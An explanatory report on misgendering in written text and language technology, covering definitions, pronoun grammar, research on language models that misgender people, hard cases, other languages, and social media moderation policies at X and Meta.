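# Misgendering in written technology: what it is, the harm it does and why it has been little studied

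## What is misgendering, and what does a reader need to know first?

Misgendering means referring to a person with a pronoun, name, title or other word that does not match the gender they identify with. People do it in speech and writing, by accident or on purpose, and computer programs that write text now do it too.

Helen Marsh is a fictional soil scientist. Her birth certificate listed her as male, her parents named her Peter, and she published under that name until she was 34, when she began living as a woman and took the name Helen. In one month, four texts mention her. A stranger who dislikes her politics posts "he's at it again". A local newspaper covers her survey of peat bogs and calls her "Mr Marsh" because the reporter worked from an old press release. A journal article cites "Peter Marsh's 2016 study" and then praises "his method". A student asks a chatbot who she is, and the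 answer starts with "she" but switches to "he" in the third sentence.

All four texts misgender her, whatever the intent behind them, because the definition depends only on whether a word fits the person. The stranger misgendered her deliberately, the reporter and the academics probably did so unknowingly, and nobody chose the chatbot's words. *MISGENDERMENDER* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) surveyed 33 adults in the United States, and respondents reported misgendering in all four of these settings, on social media, in news articles, in journal publications and in AI-generated text.

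Dictionaries define the verb *misgender* slightly differently. Oxford's online dictionary defined it as referring to someone with a word, especially a pronoun or form of address, that "does not correctly reflect ...". Merriam-Webster defines it as identifying a person's gender incorrectly, typically by using a wrong label or pronoun. In an online glossary, the trans writer Julia Serano also counts merely considering someone to be a gender they do not identify with. By that definition, a reader who silently takes Marsh for a man has misgendered her. Nobody can check a text for silent thoughts, and Hossain and colleagues use Oxford's wording almost unchanged, though it leaves many borderline cases.

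All of these definitions take the person's own account as the standard, which not everyone accepts. Some people hold that "he" and "she" refer to a person's sex, which in their view does not change, and on that usage "he led the survey" is true of Marsh. They can agree that "he" does not match her identity and still deny that it is an error. The opposing principle is gender self-determination, which Cao and Daumé (2020), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, describe as the view that each person is the "ultimate authority" on their own gender identity. "Misgendering", as defined here, refers to the mismatch and leaves open whether it is wrong.

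### Gender identity and names

Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one part of a larger whole that also includes the body, how a person dresses and behaves, and the roles society expects. The paper gives the example of Alex, who has short hair, wears mostly androgynous clothes, takes charge at work and identifies as a woman. A stranger who guessed Alex's pronoun from her haircut could easily get it wrong.

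A transgender person is someone whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth, while a cisgender person's gender matches it. Nonbinary people have a gender identity outside the categories of woman and man. They include people whose gender shifts over time and people who have no sense of gender, and some also call themselves transgender. "Gender-diverse people" is the umbrella term for everyone whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth. Cisgender people are also misgendered, as when a woman called Leslie keeps getting letters addressed to "Mr", though the consequences are usually less serious.

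A deadname is a name that a person, usually a transgender person, was given at birth and no longer uses. Marsh's deadname is "Peter". Most English speakers read Peter as a man's name, so using it can misgender her even without a pronoun. It can also reveal to readers that she is transgender.

### Pronouns

English verbs and adjectives don't mark gender, so English indicates a person's gender mostly through third-person singular pronouns. The rest of the marking comes from gendered terms, which are words other than pronouns that mark gender, such as "actress", "son" or "Mr". In French, articles, adjectives and participles also have to agree in gender, which gives a writer many more ways to misgender someone. Nearly all the research on misgendering in language technology concerns English.

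Each English pronoun has five grammatical forms. "Xe" is a neopronoun, a coined pronoun that some people use in place of he, she or they.

| Pronoun | Nominative (*she* left) | Accusative (I saw *her*) | Dependent possessive (*her* desk) | Independent possessive (it is *hers*) | Reflexive (she taught *herself*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | she | her | her | hers | herself |
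| they | they | them | their | theirs | themself |
| xe | xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |

English pronoun sets don't correspond one to one. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so "her editor thanked her" becomes "his editor thanked him", and a program that swaps words one for one will make ungrammatical sentences. "They" takes a plural verb even when it refers to one person ("they write", but "she writes").

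People often announce the pronouns they want others to use in a short form such as "she/her" or "xe/xem". Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) point out in *MISGENDERED* that you can't infer a person's gender identity from their pronouns, since a nonbinary person may go by "she" and a person who goes by "xe" need not be nonbinary. Some people accept more than one set of pronouns.

"They" came into English from Scandinavian settlers as a plural, and by the fourteenth century people were also using it for one person whose gender was unknown or irrelevant, as the linguist Dennis Baron recounted in 2015 on the blog The Web of Language. Few people minded until the end of the eighteenth century. In 1794 three women answered a newspaper critic of their singular "they" by writing "we wished to conceal the gender", and invited the critic to coin something better. Purists objected that a plural word cannot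 stand for one person. Baron replies that "you" was once only plural too, and Merriam-Webster's *A Note on the Nonbinary 'They'* makes the same comparison to explain why singular "they" takes a plural verb.

Jäggi and colleagues separate three uses of singular "they": for an unspecified person ("if a reader likes this book, they..."), for a known person whose gender the writer wants to hide, and for a particular nonbinary person. The first two have centuries of precedent, which people sometimes cite as if it covered the third. The third use is recent, and most disputes about misgendering involve it. Readers also need some help understanding it. In one experiment that Jäggi and colleagues review, people were more likely to read "they" as one nonbinary individual when the text had first introduced the character with a line like "Alex uses they/them pronouns".

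The American Dialect Society made "they" its word of the year for 2015 because people who reject "he" and "she" were using it. In 2019 Merriam-Webster added the nonbinary sense to its online dictionary and the American Psychological Association endorsed singular "they" in its guide for scholarly writing, according to WHYY's *Merriam-Webster declares 'they' its 2019 word of the year*.

Neopronouns are older than their name suggests, though their purpose has changed. Nineteenth-century writers who disliked both generic "he" and singular "they" wanted a pronoun for phrases like "any voter" or "any reader". They coined dozens, including "E, es, em" in 1841 and "thon" a few decades later. "Thon" and the later "heer" entered respected dictionaries but fell out of use. Cao and Daumé trace the current use of neopronouns back to at least the 1970s. Surveys cited by Jäggi and colleagues show that singular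 "they" is well established as the most common gender-neutral pronoun, and in one of them "ze", "zie" and "xe" come next. Swedish speakers settled instead on a single new pronoun, "hen", which the Swedish Academy added to its official glossary in 2015.

Linguists usually describe pronouns as a closed class, a small set that rarely gains members. A lot of software relies on that assumption, but neopronouns break it. In 2023, Hossain and colleagues tested eight sets of neopronouns and noted that no list could be complete because people keep coining more.

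### How software handles references to people

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds translators, search engines, grammar checkers, chatbots and other programs that handle human language. These programs can misgender people, and at least in principle they can also detect misgendering in what others write.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict, and so to write, further text. Given "Helen Marsh packed up ___ samples", it assigns a probability to "her", "his", "their" and every other candidate, then picks one. The probabilities depend on the words it has been given and on the text it learned from, in which some pronouns are much more common than others. In C4, a large collection of web pages used to train one family of models, Hossain and colleagues counted 220 times as many masculine pronouns as forms of "xe".

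Coreference is the relation between words that refer to the same person. The sentence "Marsh thanked the editor before he left" misgenders Marsh if "he" refers to Marsh, but not if it refers to the editor. Working out who a word refers to is called coreference resolution, and people find it hard too. When Hossain and colleagues first paid annotators to label posts for misgendering, some marked a post about someone who uses neutral words as misgendering because it contained "she", although "she" referred to someone else. The team rewrote its instructions and threw out the first batch of labels.

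Errors in coreference have practical consequences, and Cao and Daumé describe several. A search engine that ranks pages by how often they mention a person may miss pages about someone who uses "xe", because it doesn't connect "xyr" with the name. A program that extracts job histories from résumés may lose the earlier jobs of a man who has transitioned and changed his pronouns. These cases are plausible but hypothetical, inferred from how such systems work rather than observed.

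A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how abusive or hostile a text is. Websites use these scores to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Toxicity classifiers are poorly suited to detecting misgendering. "Mr Marsh presented his findings on Tuesday" contains no insult, but it misgenders Marsh if Marsh is a woman, which a program can't detect without information about Marsh.

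### The word, and when researchers took it up

Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of "misgender" to 1989. OxfordDictionaries.com added the word in August 2014. In *The victory of "misgender"*, a comment on the publisher's blog, the retired family therapist Reid Vanderburgh (2014) called the entry a good sign, because a group with its own vocabulary in the dictionary was at least no longer being ignored. Oxford Languages' *Spring 2022 update* (2022) lists the entry among more than 100 on sex and gender that were later revised.

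Researchers in language technology were late to study misgendering. In *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, Larson (2017) set out ethical principles for researchers who assign a gender to the people they study. In 2018, critics of automatic gender recognition, which guesses gender from photographs, raised similar worries about computer vision. Cao and Daumé built on that criticism and discussed misgendering by name, three decades after the word's first recorded use. Their example was a translation program that has to supply a pronoun and chooses the wrong one. Sunipa Dev and colleagues then argued in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) that a field that treats gender as binary helps keep nonbinary people out of sight.

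Large-scale measurement began in 2023, when Hossain and colleagues wrote sentences that state a person's pronouns and then leave a gap for one. Combining these sentences with hundreds of first names and 11 sets of pronouns produced 3.8 million test items. In 2024 the same three researchers moved from testing models to finding and correcting misgendering in existing text. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) updated the 2023 test and criticised it for asking models only to fill in pronouns, not to infer identity from them. That second task is hard to reconcile with the earlier warning that pronouns don't reveal identity.

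Most of these studies count only wrong pronouns. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, had people read 2,400 passages written by language models and found misgendering that a pronoun count misses, such as gendered terms nobody had asked for. Senko and Voigt (2025) also remark that, despite recent interest, there is little data on how people misgender and deadname others in ordinary use.

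### What writing adds

If a colleague calls Marsh "he" in a meeting, she can correct him, and he can apologise within seconds. Vanderburgh's idea of winning was an apology and no second thought. A sentence that misgenders her in a newspaper archive stays there until somebody edits it, and she may never learn that it exists.

Anyone can search for a deadname, though. To collect posts about public figures, Hossain and colleagues searched X (formerly Twitter) for each person's current name and then for their deadname, if there was one, taking 50 posts from each search. A deadname works well as a search term, which helps researchers but equally helps someone who wants to find out what Marsh used to be called.

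Writing also gets copied, unlike speech that nobody records or transcribes. Another outlet reprints the newspaper's "Mr Marsh", and the next author copies "Peter Marsh" from the journal article's reference list without opening the original paper. Even if the newspaper later corrects its page, the copies stay wrong. Some may end up in the training text for the next language model, which can then call Marsh "he" when a student asks about her, and the student may paste the answer into an essay.

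Written misgendering raises three questions: what happens and how often, what harm it does to people like Marsh, and why the researchers who build and study language software neglected it for so long.

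## Which words and sentences count as misgendering?

Almost everyone who accepts the definition would agree that "Mr Marsh" misgenders Helen Marsh. They disagree about sentences that seem wrong even though every word fits her, and about wrong words from writers who meant no harm. McNamarah (2021), in *Misgendering*, an article in the *California Law Review*, counts two things as misgendering: using terms, titles, names or pronouns that don't fit a person's gender, and failing to use ones that do. Dictionary definitions mention only the first, and several of the hard cases depend on whether the second counts.

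### The basic forms

"Marsh presented his findings" misgenders Marsh if Marsh doesn't use "he". Both "he" and "she" are wrong for a nonbinary person who uses "they". McNamarah finds "it" particularly offensive because English speakers usually reserve that word for objects.

Gendered terms that can misgender someone include "Mr" and "sir", job titles such as "chairman", and family words. "Anna Cole's husband runs the bog survey" misgenders Marsh if she is Anna Cole's wife, even though the sentence contains neither Marsh's name nor a pronoun. Gendered terms are harder to predict than pronouns. One nonbinary person may like being called their parents' "daughter" while another hates it, and you can't tell which from their pronouns.

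McNamarah treats deadnaming as a form of misgendering because most names are gendered, but mentions other writers who consider it slightly different. The distinction makes sense when the old name is gender-neutral. Suppose a trans woman called Claire used to be called Robin. A writer who still calls her Robin has deadnamed her without attributing any gender to her, so this isn't misgendering by the definition used here. Such cases are probably uncommon, and Hossain and colleagues' simple detection rules flag any deadname, gendered or not.

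The last form is an outright statement about someone's gender, such as "Marsh is a man" or "Marsh is not a woman". The second misgenders Marsh even though its only gendered word, "woman", is the right one for her. Both statements misgender her because they contradict her account of her gender, even if the writer believes that a person's sex determines their gender.

### Quotations, questions and the past

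A newspaper reports that Councillor Webb told a meeting, "He has no business surveying our bog." Webb misgendered Marsh, but the reporter did not, because the reporter only repeated Webb's word and attributed it to him. Hossain and colleagues followed the same principle when they labelled posts for their dataset. They recorded no misgendering in a post that quoted a sentence about a trans man's transition, including his deadname, to discuss that sentence.

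The reporter does misgender Marsh in the paraphrase "Webb said he had no business surveying the bog", because the reporter chose "he" and could have written "she" without misreporting Webb. But Marsh has to read the wrong pronoun whether Webb is quoted or paraphrased, so anyone who judges by the effect on her might count the quotation too.

Marsh may well find the question "Should Marsh use the women's changing room?" insulting, but no word in it gives her the wrong gender. Hossain and colleagues labelled a similar question about a trans man as not misgendering. "Is he going to use the women's changing room?" does misgender her. In the philosophy paper *He/She/They/Ze*, Dembroff and Wodak (2018) rely on the widely held view that "he" and "she" presuppose a person's gender, meaning that the speaker takes it for granted without asserting it. A presupposition remains when a sentence is turned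 into a question. Anyone who answers just "yes" or "no" leaves "he" unchallenged, and Dembroff and Wodak point out that presuppositions are harder to challenge than open assertions.

The question "Is Marsh a man?" neither asserts nor presupposes that she is one. It isn't misgendering when a stranger asks because they want to know. When Webb asks it, already knowing how Marsh would answer, it works as a denial of that answer, and two careful readers could disagree about whether to label it misgendering.

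Descriptions of the past are hard to classify because the old words once seemed correct to everybody. "As a boy, Marsh collected fossils" misgenders her by default, since the sentence is about the woman she is now and "as a child" would work as well. If Marsh herself says "when I was a boy", a biographer who uses the same wording isn't misgendering her. "I used to think of Marsh as a man" describes the speaker's former belief, so it isn't misgendering either, and Hossain and colleagues labelled a similar sentence as not misgendering.

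### Neutral words and missing pronouns

"Webb said he opposed the survey, and Marsh said they supported it." Marsh uses "she". Can a neutral pronoun misgender her?

Dembroff and Wodak distinguish denying someone's gender from merely not affirming it. Calling a woman "Dr Marsh" doesn't affirm her gender, and nobody objects. Finnish has no gendered pronouns, so its speakers never affirm anyone's gender with a pronoun. If "they" is neutral, it should be just as harmless, and often it is. A traveller waiting for a friend can say "they're running late" and then, on spotting him, "there he is". If the traveller had first said "she's running late", the switch to "he" would sound like a mistake. This suggests that gender isn't part of the meaning of "they".

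But readers also draw conclusions from a writer's choices. The sentence uses "he" for Webb and "they" for Marsh, so a reader will infer that Marsh is neither a man nor a woman. Dembroff and Wodak accept that "they" can misgender a trans woman in this way, and they cite Serano's complaint that people seem to use neutral pronouns such as "ze" only for trans people. The sentence therefore misgenders Marsh. It would not if the article used "they" for everyone or if the writer didn't know her pronouns.

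Microsoft researchers Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*. They count neutral language as misgendering if the program had access to the person's preferred gendered pronouns. Under that rule, the article that used "they" for everyone could misgender Webb as well as Marsh. Dembroff and Wodak would like English to drop "he" and "she" altogether, so they could hardly agree. The Microsoft rule is easier to apply because a checker needs to know only one person's pronouns, but a lot of writing that doesn't deny anyone's gender would count as misgendering.

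Some writers avoid using any pronoun for a particular person, as in "Marsh presented Marsh's results and took questions on Marsh's methods. Dr Cole then presented hers." McNamarah calls this "unpronouning" when a writer deliberately does it to gender-diverse people and not to others. McNamarah compares misgendering with older insults that use ordinary words or leave words out, such as calling a grown Black man "boy", or calling a woman doctor "Lisa" when she has introduced herself by her title. Neither word is a slur in the dictionary, but McNamarah argues that the context makes them demeaning, and the same can be true of a missing "she".

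The argument is good, but the pattern alone doesn't prove disrespect. German speakers often repeat a nonbinary person's name because no neutral pronoun has become standard, according to research that Jäggi and colleagues review. Subramonian and colleagues found a language model that avoided pronouns for people who use "xe" but produced other pronouns correctly. No single sentence about Marsh and her results misgenders her, and a reader would notice the pattern only by comparing those sentences with the ones about Cole. If the writer knows her pronouns and withholds them only from her, this is misgendering under McNamarah's definition but not under the dictionaries' definitions.

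After Virginia elected Danica Roem, its first transgender elected official, the majority leader of the state's House proposed replacing "Gentleman" and "Gentlewoman" with "Delegate" for all members. McNamarah describes the proposal as an apparent attempt to avoid acknowledging that Roem is a woman, and treats it as misgendering. Dembroff and Wodak's reasoning implies that a neutral title shared by everyone doesn't deny anyone's gender. Their reasoning gives the better definition here, because a bad motive would be a reason to criticise the proposal but wouldn't make "Delegate" a wrong word for Roem.

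### Slips, deliberate acts and the law

A week after Marsh announces her new name, an old friend writes, "Peter's draft is attached." Webb posts, "Peter is at it again." Both messages misgender her by using the wrong name.

McNamarah sorts such cases by the writer's state of mind. The friend's slip is accidental, a product of habit, while Webb's post is intentional, because he knows the right name and rejects it. In McNamarah's test case, someone calls a woman "she", learns that she is transgender and switches to "he". The switch must be deliberate, because the speaker had already used the right word without difficulty. Some who misgender people deliberately want to hurt them, and others want to express a belief, for instance that nobody is nonbinary.

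McNamarah places negligence, a wrong guess by someone who could have asked, between habit and intention, and advises asking everyone. Dembroff and Wodak describe a lecturer who wants to refer to an androgynous stranger at the back of the hall, and think it would be "grossly inappropriate" to ask the student's gender identity in public. The two positions are closer than they look, because asking for pronouns is a smaller request than asking for an identity, but even that can put someone on the spot in a full lecture hall. Writers rarely have this excuse, and the reporter who copied "Mr Marsh" from an old press release had time to email her.

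Courts need a narrower definition because they impose penalties. A 2017 Californian law prohibits staff in long-term care homes from "willfully and repeatedly" failing to use a resident's preferred name or pronouns after being clearly informed of them (Ettinger, 2025, *Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of anti-misgendering statute*). An appeal court ruled in 2021 that the provision violated free speech, objecting that it criminalised even "occasional, isolated, off-hand instances" (quoted in Religlaw, *California law barring misgendering of long term care residents violates 1st amendment*). California's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in November 2025. *Taking Offense v. State of California*, Chief Justice Guerrero's opinion for the court, sometimes uses "misgendering" as shorthand for the wilful and repeated failure that the statute describes, which excludes the old friend's slip.

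The court also looked at the effect on the resident. According to Watermark Out News' *California Supreme Court upholds law that protects rights of LGBT long-term care*, such misgendering by staff violates the law when it happens in the resident's presence, the resident hears or sees it, and the resident is harmed because they perceive it as abusive. A nurse's use of "he" in an email the resident never sees would not meet that test.

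These limits make sense for punishment but make a poor definition of misgendering in written text. If misgendering required intent, a chatbot could never do it. If it required an effect on the person, "Peter is at it again" would not count until Marsh found it. It is better to define misgendering by the mismatch, and to use intent to judge blame and effect to judge harm.

### Several sets of pronouns, and secrets

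Noor Vance, another fictional person, uses "xe" among friends and "they" at work. Respondents to the survey by Hossain and colleagues described a similar practice, using neopronouns in LGBTQ+ settings and "they" elsewhere. The company newsletter prints, "Vance said xe would lead the project." This sentence doesn't misgender Vance, because "xe" fits Vance's gender, but it goes against Vance's wishes and may tell the whole company something Vance had told only friends.

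Some people's gender changes over time. Dembroff and Wodak discuss a person who moved between "guy mode" and "female mode" several times a day, so that even close friends couldn't always keep up. They conclude that anyone who always used "he", or always "she", would misgender this person part of the time. The literal definition supports their conclusion, but nobody could apply that definition in practice. A workable test is whether the person accepts the word in that setting, regardless of how they feel at that moment.

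Using the correct pronoun for someone can harm them by revealing that they are transgender. Dembroff and Wodak imagine Asher, a new graduate student who is a man but whom most people take for a woman. His adviser calls him "she", and he must either correct her, which reveals that he is transgender, or let the mistake stand. If a friend who knows then emails the adviser, "Asher loves the lab, and he starts on Monday," the friend genders Asher correctly but also outs him. The adviser's "she" misgenders Asher, yet he may prefer it until he decides to tell people. A program that replaced every "she" with "he" for Asher would remove the misgendering but would also out him.

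### Languages in which more words carry gender

In English, a checker that looks at names, pronouns and a list of gendered terms will catch most words that misgender someone. Other languages differ a lot in which parts of speech carry gender. *EuroGEST* (2025), a study of gender stereotypes in language models, has a table of these differences for European languages. Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish don't mark gender on any part of speech. Danish and Swedish, like English, mark it only on pronouns. Spanish and Portuguese also mark it on nouns, articles and adjectives, and Czech, Croatian and Lithuanian mark it on verbs as well.

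Take two short sentences about Marsh: "Helen Marsh is a well-known researcher. She arrived tired." The English has one gendered pronoun and no other gendered word apart from her name. In French it becomes *Helen Marsh est une chercheuse connue. Elle est arrivée fatiguée.* If a writer takes her for a man, six words change:

| | Article | Noun | Adjective | Pronoun | Participle | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
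| Correct for Marsh | une | chercheuse | connue | elle | arrivée | fatiguée |
| Misgenders Marsh | un | chercheur | connu | il | arrivé | fatigué |

A program that corrected only the pronoun would leave five errors. The sentence *Helen Marsh est arrivé fatigué* has no pronoun but still misgenders her twice. The correct version, *Helen Marsh est arrivée fatiguée*, sounds the same because the extra "e" is silent, so this misgendering exists only in writing. A missing "e" can also be an ordinary spelling mistake, and a reader can't always tell which it is.

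Conversely, a feminine or masculine form can attribute no gender to anyone. A French writer who wants to conceal a man's gender can call him *une personne* and continue with *elle*, because the pronoun agrees with the feminine noun. Sitaram and colleagues note that Spanish uses the masculine for a group of ten women and one man. If Marsh were one of the ten women, the masculine plural would not misgender her by the usual convention. The test in such languages has to distinguish words that agree with a noun from words that describe a person.

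For nonbinary people, there may be no agreed form to test against. Someone who uses the French pronoun *iel* still needs an ending on *arrivé*. Proposals reviewed by Jäggi and colleagues include *-é·e*, *-é·e·x* and a new invariable *-ez*, and some bilingual nonbinary people switch to English to avoid the choice. Sitaram and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language about the guidance on neutral wording for that language. One Hebrew speaker said that adding a dot or a dash wasn't acceptable and might disturb the flow of reading. A Russian speaker found plural pronouns for one person very unnatural, so the English use of "they" doesn't carry over to Russian.

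Bias tests often compare two sentences that differ only in gender. This is harder in heavily gendered languages, where changing the gender can change almost the whole sentence, according to the survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025). Most of the studies in the survey (72) represented only men and women, while 18 considered nonbinary identities and 8 considered transgender identities.

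### What a dataset builder has to decide

Anyone who wants to label thousands of texts must reduce the question of what counts as misgendering to a few rules. They usually compare each text with a gender profile, which records a person's name, gender, pronouns, accepted gendered terms and any deadname.

Somebody has to decide what goes into the profile and whether a text conflicts with it. Asking the person would respect self-determination, but it is slow and leaves out people who can't safely answer. Hossain and colleagues built profiles of 30 public figures who had openly declared their gender, using details from Wikidata and Wikipedia. Three paid crowd workers judged each text and agreed 87.4% of the time on whether it contained misgendering. The data include no private individuals and nobody who uses a neopronoun. The people in the profiles did not help label the texts, so the dataset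 can't show whether they would have minded a particular joke or question.

Whether a text misgenders someone can depend on the date used to judge it, because genders, names and pronouns change. Suppose a reviewer wrote "his method" in 2017 about a paper by Peter Marsh, years before anyone knew her as Helen. The reviewer made no mistake given what Marsh had told people then, but the review misgenders her according to her profile today. Judging the review by what was known in 2017 is fairer to the reviewer, but it doesn't count as misgendering a text that people can still read and copy. Hossain and colleagues used the information available when they did the research and made no allowance for later changes.

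A profile can also be based on weak evidence. Hossain and colleagues inferred acceptable gendered terms from pronouns, with feminine terms for "she", masculine for "he" and neutral for "they". "Actress" would then count as correct for a nonbinary person who uses "she" but dislikes the word. They also recorded a birth name as a deadname if it differed from the person's current name, which would include the birth name of a nonbinary singer who uses an ordinary stage name. Profiles can contain mistakes too, and the published paper lists one man's accepted terms as "masculine, neutral" in one place and "feminine" in two others.

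A person's own words are better evidence, but they aren't perfect. McNamarah describes people who misgender themselves out of habit, when using a second language, or to stay safe around an employer or a court. If a researcher found a lease signed "Mr P. Marsh", Marsh might have used "Mr" because she was wary of her landlord.

Often there is no evidence of a person's gender, and whoever builds a dataset must decide whether a guess counts as misgendering. Sitaram and colleagues call an output a "gender mistake" if it contradicts information the program had about someone's gender, and a "gender assumption" if it assigns a gender without any such information. They asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to summarise invented meetings in many languages. When the model had no special instructions, native speakers found gender mistakes in 26% of the summaries and gender assumptions in 70%. A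 dataset that counts only contradictions would leave out most of those assumptions, but counting every guess would include some that might be right.

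## How does misgendering appear on social media?

A woman could be misgendered on social media in three ways. Someone she knows may call her "he" while arguing with her in a comment thread. If she becomes well known, strangers may misgender her deliberately and in large numbers. The platform may also list her as male in her account settings because its software guessed her gender wrong.

### Counting wrong words in posts

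Researchers can easily look up a celebrity's gender, but they usually can't find out the genders of two strangers arguing under a video. Evidence about the misgendering of ordinary users therefore comes from asking the people targeted. Most of the 33 people surveyed by Hossain and colleagues had experienced misgendering on social media, which shows that it happens but not how often.

Researchers have counted misgendering in posts about public figures. For *She’ll Never Be a Man*, Sevilla Requena (2024) collected 400 English-language posts published on X between January 2023 and April 2024. Half were about an actor who is a trans man and uses "he" or "they", and half were about a trans woman known for documenting her transition online, who uses "she" or "they". Two annotators labelled the posts, and they agreed well on a check of 100 (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is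 what chance would produce).

| Words used for the person | Posts about the trans man | Posts about the trans woman |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pronoun | 79 | 70 |
| Another wrong gendered word, such as "girl" or "dude" | 28 | 34 |
| Correct gendered words | 47 | 12 |
| No gendered words | 47 | 84 |

The first column adds up to 201 because the published figures are off by one. Just over half of the posts misgendered their subject, at about the same rate for both people. The two differed much more in how often posts gendered them correctly. Sevilla Requena suggests that this is because trans women face misogyny as well as transphobia. That may be true, but with only one person in each group, the gap could just as easily come from other differences between these two people.

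Annotators labelled all but about three of the misgendering posts negative in tone. They were instructed to judge tone by first considering whether the language respected or misrepresented the person's gender, so a post with the wrong pronoun was likely to get a negative label for that reason alone. The link between misgendering and negative tone therefore comes partly from the method, and it is not strong evidence that misgendering goes with hostility.

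The measured rate of misgendering also depends heavily on whose name you search for. Hossain and colleagues annotated posts about 30 public figures and found misgendering in 6.8% of X posts and about 22% of YouTube comments. Sevilla Requena chose two people whose transitions had caused controversy, to be sure of finding enough posts, and drew on X's "Top" results. Neither study can be used to estimate the share of all posts about transgender people that misgender them. The search for current names also left out posts that used only a deadname, which probably include some of the most hostile ones.

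Sevilla Requena describes the misgendering as intentional. That is a reasonable assumption when the person is famous for being transgender, though the annotators saw only the words. Showing that any of it was organised would take data on the accounts, such as who posted first and who copied whom, which neither study examined.

### Twitter's ban and its return as X's weaker rule

In 2018, Twitter banned repeated slurs and other degrading content about protected groups, including "targeted misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals". It introduced the rule in October, but few people noticed until November, according to INTO's *Twitter Bans Misgendering and Deadnaming in Effort to Fight Transphobic Hate Speech* (2018). The word "targeted" presumably excluded slips, such as an old friend writing "Peter's draft is attached". Twitter's stated reason, quoted in PinkNews' *Twitter bans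 misgendering and deadnaming in pro-trans move* (2018), was that abuse can make it harder for people to express themselves.

GLAAD, an American LGBTQ media advocacy group, used archived copies of the policy page to establish that the sentence on misgendering was removed between 7 and 8 April 2023. Metro Weekly reported that Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the year before, removed the rule in response to users who complained about being banned for anti-transgender posts. Musk presents himself as a defender of free speech, so the removal appealed to the free expression of users silenced by bans. Twitter's 2018 decision had also appealed to free expression, but for people silenced by abuse.

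X introduced a weaker rule in January 2024, as Engadget's *X reinstates policy against deadnaming and misgendering* reported. It would now "reduce the visibility" of posts that purposely used the wrong pronouns for someone, or a name that person had given up in transition. Tech Policy Press' *X's Updated Misgendering and Deadnaming Policy Should Concern All Social Media Users* pointed out that Twitter had once deleted such posts and could suspend the accounts that posted them. It also objected that X would act only on reports from the target, not from friends or witnesses.

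That version lasted about two months. On 3 March 2024 X added the words "where required by local laws", according to its *California Terms of Service Report*. Hughes (2024), in *Elon Musk's X Quietly Changes Pronoun Rules, Reigniting Free Speech Concerns*, wrote at the time that this meant Brazil. The wording had not changed by June 2026. X requires a report from the target because of "the complexity of determining whether such a violation has occurred", according to its *Abuse and Harassment*. This is a real difficulty, since X has no way of knowing what name Marsh's colleagues should use unless she tells it, but in most of the world X no longer promises to act even when she does.

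Sevilla Requena's published counts don't show whether the ban reduced misgendering, because they combine posts from before and after both its removal and its partial return. Even separate counts would be hard to interpret, because news about the two people also affected what users wrote.

### Meta and the two videos

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has two policies relevant to misgendering. Its hate speech policy covers attacks on people for belonging to a protected group, and its bullying policy covers attacks on individuals. On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote the hate speech policy and renamed it the Hateful Conduct policy.

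The marked-up text in Meta's *Hateful conduct* shows that Meta deleted a ban on statements that a protected group doesn't or shouldn't exist, and an example that treated calling transgender or nonbinary people "it" as dehumanising. New wording allows users to allege mental illness "when based on gender or sexual orientation" and to argue for excluding people from bathrooms and sports on the basis of sex or gender.

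PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the changes were about "restoring free expression". He also argued that moderators made too many mistakes and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts affects millions of people, according to The Blaze's *Meta will allow 'allegations of mental illness' regarding transgenderism and sexuality*. GLAAD replied that the changes would harm the groups that lost protection and expose everyone else to unmoderated hate. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) noted that Meta had also cut a line connecting hate speech with offline violence. Zuckerberg's arithmetic is sound, but it is a reason to remove fewer posts in general and doesn't explain why insults about mental illness should be acceptable for gender and sexual orientation in particular.

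These changes affected misgendering less than the coverage suggested. In Meta's view, the deleted ban on denying that a group exists had never covered ordinary misgendering, because calling a trans woman male denies that she belongs to the group, not that the group exists. Meta set out this view in two cases before the Oversight Board, which it established to review its content decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can ignore its policy recommendations.

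The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) concerns two posts from 2024. A Facebook video shows a woman confronting a transgender woman for using the women's bathroom at an American university. Its caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". An Instagram video shows a transgender girl winning a state-level race. Its caption names her, calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl" and uses male pronouns. People viewed the Facebook video about 43,000 times and the Instagram video about 140,000 times.

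A majority of the Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave both posts up. The majority reasoned that access to bathrooms and sports is a matter of public debate, that human rights law protects offensive opinions, and that removing these posts was too weakly connected to preventing harm. A minority found that both posts attacked identifiable people by denying their gender, at a time of worsening violence against LGBTQ people, and created an imminent risk of discrimination or violence. The two sides disagreed mainly about how closely a post must be linked to later harm before a platform should remove it.

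Meta's bullying policy bars "claims about gender identity", which Meta confirmed includes misgendering. When the target is a private adult, however, the rule applies only if that person reports the post. Nine other users reported the bathroom video, but the woman in it did not. Meta would have found a violation if she had, and the whole Board agreed that Meta had applied this rule correctly.

The athlete didn't need to report anything, because she was under 18. Meta still denied her the protection because it classed her as a "voluntary public figure" who had engaged with her fame, partly because she had spoken to a school newspaper about her transition. The majority accepted the classification because she had chosen to compete in a championship that attracted media attention. The minority answered that a child who enters a race hasn't chosen to be famous for her gender identity. The minority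 has the better argument, because most of the attention came from other people's objections to her, and those objections then reduced her protection.

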